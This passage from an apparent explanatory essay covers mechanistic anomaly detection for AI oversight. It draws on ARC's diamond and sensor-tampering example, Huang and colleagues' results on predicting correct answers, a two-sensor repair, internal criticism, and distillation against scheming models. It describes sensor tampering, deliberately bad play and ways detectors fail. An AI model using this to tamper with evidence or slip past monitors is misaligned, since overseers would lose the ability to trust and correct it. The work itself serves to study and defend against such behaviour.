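A mechanism can work on every trusted input and fail on others. A method of addition that never carries into a fourth digit gets every sum below 1,000 right, but gives 300 for 600 + 700. Similarly, a network that checks whether the diamond is visible, not whether it is present, is wrong when the diamond is present but hidden, or absent but still appears to be there.

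Huang and colleagues' work on predicting correct answers gives some evidence of how often this happens. They changed the inputs in ten ways across five tasks, picking changes that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less accurate. As before, they predicted which answers were right by copying a variable's value into runs on inputs the model had answered correctly. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for half of the changes, with the best version of the confidence score for each.

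| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Copying the variable | Model's confidence | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Factual recall, different examples in prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
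| Following instructions, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Across all ten changes, Huang and colleagues report that copying the variable improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The method did best where researchers understood the mechanism well. On the name task, whether the model still used the known mechanism predicted almost perfectly whether its answer was right. The prediction was less accurate on the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects and have only one known mechanism in common, the one for answering multiple-choice questions. This is probably because a model can get the law or the algebra wrong and still choose an option in the usual way.

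Which part of the mechanism they checked also mattered. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A right answer and a wrong one can therefore share the early part of a mechanism.

In its simplest version, the method checks whether the copied value reproduces the answer the model gave to the new input. If the model computed the wrong value but used it in the normal way, the copy would reproduce the wrong answer and the input would pass. The results therefore support premise 4 for a few well-understood tasks, but they don't show that it holds generally. A correct answer can also be harmful.

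### A clever defense looks like an anomaly

An unusual mechanism doesn't reliably indicate a bad output either. Christiano describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defense stops a thief, or a thief tampers with the sensors. Suppose there were no robberies on the trusted set. The table shows the effects relative to a case where the diamond is gone and nobody has tampered with anything.

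| What happens | Effect through "nobody steals" | Effect through "defense works" | Effect through tampering | Effect through "diamond is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thief | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defense stops a thief | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thief tampers with sensors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The usual path, through "nobody steals", carries none of the effect either when the defense works or when the thief tampers. A detector that checks only that path would rate both cases as equally suspicious. Christiano describes this as anomaly detection working too well.

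This could be a serious limitation, because we often want an AI to do something new. One commenter pointed out that a safe cure for cancer can't work "for the normal reason" if no cure has ever existed. Christiano answered, as Xu did about the devil's chess game, that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, whatever made them healthy. In the table, this means measuring the effect through "diamond is safe", which is the same whether or not a thief came. If we know which internal variable represents this, we can already measure its effect. The difficulty is finding that variable without relying on a label.

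### Finding the diamond with two sensors

ARC proposes fixing this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In ordinary conditions, the camera and the plate both respond to the diamond, so their readings agree more often than they would by chance. In Xu's example, the diamond is there half the time and each sensor fires half the time. Independent sensors would both fire 25% of the time, but these both fire 50% of the time.

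The repair looks for the latest cause that both readings share. When nobody steals the diamond, and when a defense protects it, the causes converge at "the diamond is safe" before branching out to the sensors. Christiano suggests finding that point as follows:

1. Consider the sub-explanations that account for nearly all the trusted cases in which both sensors show the diamond, as in ARC's worst-case rule.
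2. Keep only those that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input.
3. Among these, choose the one that explains least of the agreement between the sensors on the new input.
4. Flag the input if much of the agreement is left unexplained.

When a defense works, an explanation of the camera's reading has to include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety. An explanation of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set has to include the fact that the diamond's safety affects both sensors together. Combined, these two links explain why the sensors agree now, so the rule doesn't flag the defense. With tampering, an explanation has to include the link from the tampering to each sensor, but it can leave out the tampering's contribution to their agreement, because that contribution was negligible on the trusted set. The current agreement is then unexplained, so the rule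 flags the input.

The repair is only a sketch because it depends on details of ARC's unfinished theory of explanation. Christiano mostly paused work on it until those details were settled, and was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this solution. Path-specific effects can't implement the repair directly, because no single arrow in the graph carries only the agreement.

A good replica could also be a problem. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake with the same appearance and weight, the object on the plate again causes both readings. That object was always the diamond in the trusted set, so two sensors might pick out "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond" instead of the diamond. More sensors would help only if at least one of them gave a different reading for the replica.

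### Criticism from inside ARC

The former ARC researcher, who worked on these ideas until January 2025, later gave several reasons for pessimism about them, the most serious being that nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. Another was that a detector might constantly raise false alarms. If robbers and defenders start using swarms of tiny robots that rely on new physics, it is hard to see why a detector should flag camera tampering as abnormal but not a successful defense. The researcher suspected that even a slightly different drill might set off the alarm, while others at ARC expected this only in stranger situations. They had no way to settle the disagreement without an algorithm.

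A later version of the repair exploits the fact that half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. If we delete half the steps of an honest defense, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras still agree that it is gone. If we delete half the steps of a plan to fake two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. The researcher thought this was clever but saw several problems:

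- Nobody knew how to delete parts of a plan, or of an explanation, in a principled way.
- A plan with 20 steps has 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets to check, although a good search might avoid checking most of them.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of its own steps might then just mean that the tampering never happened.
- A thief might tamper with the cameras while the AI protects them. Deleting half of the AI's protection could make the cameras disagree, and the detector would flag an honest defense.

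ARC acknowledged the last problem and had no solution to it.

ARC also studied an easier problem, in which a slow model is known to be safe and the detector has to flag when a faster model would give a different answer. This makes "anomaly" well defined, but the researcher doubted that it helped. A slow program could choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while a neural network chooses them almost instantly. They might often choose the same move without sharing any intermediate steps, so comparing their mechanisms wouldn't reveal when the network had deliberately played badly.

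An ARC colleague agreed that false alarms were among the most worrying problems, but thought the research didn't depend on this use, because a theory of explanation that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something. Christiano later responded to the researcher's worry that an explanation might treat "the model behaves well" as a brute fact, and so miss deception. He said ARC now intends to explain everything the network computes and take only facts about the data as given. It prefers simple facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

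If ARC can find such explanations, they would answer the worry about brute facts, but they would leave open how to distinguish a clever defense from tampering. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". ARC also hopes to use explanations to predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input, then train it to behave well there. That would be better than relying on premise 4, because ARC would work out what the mechanism does on those inputs instead of assuming it stays good.

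### Using a distilled model instead

To distill a model, researchers train a second, usually smaller, model to imitate its outputs. If they do this on trusted inputs, they can flag any new input on which the two models disagree by more than some threshold. But critics ask why, if the distilled model is trustworthy, we shouldn't just use its answers. Running one model takes less compute than running two, and the distilled model answers every input, including those the detector would reject. However, the original model's answers may be somewhat better on the inputs that pass.

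Suppose that, in the OR circuit, the distilled model learns to output 1 exactly when H1 is 1, which matches every trusted output. On the tampered input (0,1), the original outputs 1 and the distilled model outputs 0, so comparing them reveals the tampering. On (1,1), both output 1, so comparing them does not reveal the tampering. The distilled model might also have learned nothing about clever defenses, and would then disagree with the original about those too.

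Defenders of anomaly detection accept that simple distillation is better than a detector that only compares outputs. They hope that comparing mechanisms would cause fewer false alarms, because a large difference in outputs could be acceptable if the original model reached its answer for the usual immediate reasons. This would work only if the detector can ignore harmless novelty earlier in the causal chain, which the two-sensor repair is supposed to do.

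Distillation may have a separate benefit if the original model is scheming. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests that a distilled model might act like a random draw from many possible schemers rather than a single coherent agent. These schemers would all behave the same on the inputs used for distillation but follow different strategies on other inputs. This could be considerably safer than one schemer with a consistent plan because coordinated misbehavior would be harder, though any particular answer could still be bad.

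A related option is pruning, which removes the parts of a network that aren't needed for the trusted inputs. In the OR circuit, pruning would remove the path through H2, so tampering could no longer affect the output. In a larger network, it could also remove the ability to devise a clever defense, if none of the trusted inputs required one.
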